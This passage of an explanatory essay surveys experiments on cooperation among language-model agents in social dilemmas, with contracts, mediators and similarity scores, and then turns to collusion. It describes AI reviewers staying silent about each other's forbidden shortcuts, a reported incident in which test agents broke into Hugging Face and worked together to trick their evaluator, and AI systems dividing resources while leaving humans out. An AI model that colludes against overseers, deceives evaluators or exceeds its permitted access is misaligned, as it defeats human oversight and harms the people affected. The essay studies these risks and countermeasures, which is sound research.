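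Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents punish and reward each other. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which was increased by 60% and then divided equally. Agents could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't. In the first, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give it one.

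Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o contributed 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more when it reasoned more, from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Its average payoff still fell from 43.7 to 37.0, probably because it used more punishment relative to rewards at the higher settings. Its agents would have had 40 if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded.

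All of these models are at least a generation old. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without extra reasoning. The difference Li and Shirado observed had largely disappeared in such games because models without extra reasoning now defected too.

### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tried to restore cooperation by changing the game instead of the models. They compared repeated play with three other mechanisms:

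- **Reputation:** agents meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party choose for them, and they know its rule in advance.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

Suppose Ann and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. If only Ben defects, he gets 1 and Ann gets 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Under the contract, each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

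A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for any player who uses it alone. If Ann uses it, Ben gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by acting on his own. If she doesn't, he loses nothing by using it. This resembles a logical handshake, except that the mediator does the checking instead of the players.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support any outcome that all players strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, the mechanisms' results differed greatly. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average scores for six language models that played one another in four social dilemmas. A score of 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earned more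 became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with histories of earlier partners too | 0.227 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Selection favoured defection when no mechanism supported cooperation, but almost complete cooperation under repeated play, mediation and contracts. The models didn't have to care about each other, because cooperating had become the best way to raise their own payoffs.

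Extra information about reputation seems to have made things worse. Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives obvious, while a model has to guess what a partner's history means. But the study tried only one or two versions of each mechanism, and agents in the reputation games had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. The models ranged from GPT-4o, from 2024, to Google's Gemini 3 family, so stronger models might produce a different ranking.

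### Telling models how alike they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested whether knowing that a partner is similar can also lead to cooperation. Before a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six of the nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed both actions throughout. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models than the small ones in this test. Ten trials per score are also too few to give precise rates.

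The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They often treated the score as the chance that their partner would make the same choice, much as in superrationality. Kundu and colleagues use b for the probability that a partner will follow if an agent changes its strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, switching from defection to cooperation raises an agent's expected payoff when b is above one half, the same threshold as for Meulemans and colleagues' identical agents. When b is 0, the partner never follows, and the calculation is the same as for a Nash equilibrium.

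But models could cooperate without a meaningful score. The choice of test behind the score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores based on random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models also tended to rate a partner as very similar to themselves after reading its reasoning. A false score could therefore lead a model to cooperate with a partner that will defect.

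### When cooperation becomes collusion

Two sellers can use the contract between Ann and Ben to fix prices. Suppose each gets 2 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one, but if one undercuts the other, the one who undercuts gets 3 and the other gets 0. If any seller who charges the low price has to pay 2 to the other, both will charge the high price. The contract works as well for the sellers as it did for Ann and Ben, but buyers have to pay the higher price.

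Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents but defeats the purpose of the people or rules they answer to. Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that check each other's work. Suppose two systems have each taken a forbidden shortcut, and each can report the other for a reward. If their payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, staying silent is cooperating and reporting is defecting, so their overseers want both to defect.

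If each system can verify that the other will stay silent, both can do so safely. Transparency therefore helps them stay silent for the same reason it helped Bill and Rose exchange caps. DupocBot would act the same way whether C meant handing over a cap or hiding a mistake. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, even partial transparency could be enough for this.

A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't show that a mechanism is safe. Tewolde argues that tests should also identify who benefits and who is harmed. His group is now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

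### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, later published reports on the incident. According to Duclaux and colleagues' summary, the agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

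Ending its own run seems irrational for an agent that cares only about its own result. Duclaux and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest program games as one way to model such cooperation. They don't claim that the agents used proofs or read each other's code.

The incident shows that many agents can work together against their operators' wishes, but not which mechanism led them to cooperate. They could pass information to one another, so they didn't have to rely on superrationality. If they ran on similar models, they may have expected one another to reason alike, as the models that Kundu and colleagues tested often did. If they all wanted only to trick the evaluator, an agent that gave up its own run may have faced no dilemma. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the agents expected of each other and whether they would have helped agents with different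 goals.

### Could AI systems settle without people?

Powerful AI systems with different goals could agree to divide whatever they can gain, rather than keep each other in check as people might hope. Suppose two systems and humanity could split 90 units of some resource equally, getting 30 each. If the systems can secure all 90 without human help, they can take 45 each and leave people with nothing.

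People would find it hard to join such an agreement if it depended on verification, because a person can't prove what they will do the way a program can by showing its code to another program. They may also be unable to check whether the systems will keep their side. This extends the earlier argument that a powerful system has no reason to keep a promise to share if people can't tell beforehand whether it will.

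The argument assumes that the systems can verify each other much better than people can verify them. This may not be true of neural networks, which have no short, readable program. The systems would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. They may need people's help to obtain those gains, which would give people something to bargain with.

Another reply is that people can control what the systems know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can choose. For example, an overseer could hide which model each reviewer runs on and prevent the reviewers from communicating. If neither reviewer can tell whether the other will stay silent, each has more reason to report. Results from Kundu and colleagues give this some support, since most models defected when nobody mentioned similarity.

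But hiding accurate information may not be enough if models cooperate on the basis of meaningless scores. A system that checks another's work may have to read its reasoning, and may infer from it that the two are alike. Overseers also have to keep the agents apart, which may be difficult and may prevent cooperation that would have helped people.

People can instead make agents more transparent to their overseers than to each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams can inspect an agent's strategy if it is a program. They could then check it for agreements to stay silent or fix prices before it runs. This works only if the program determines what the agent does and the inspectors can recognise code written to mislead them.
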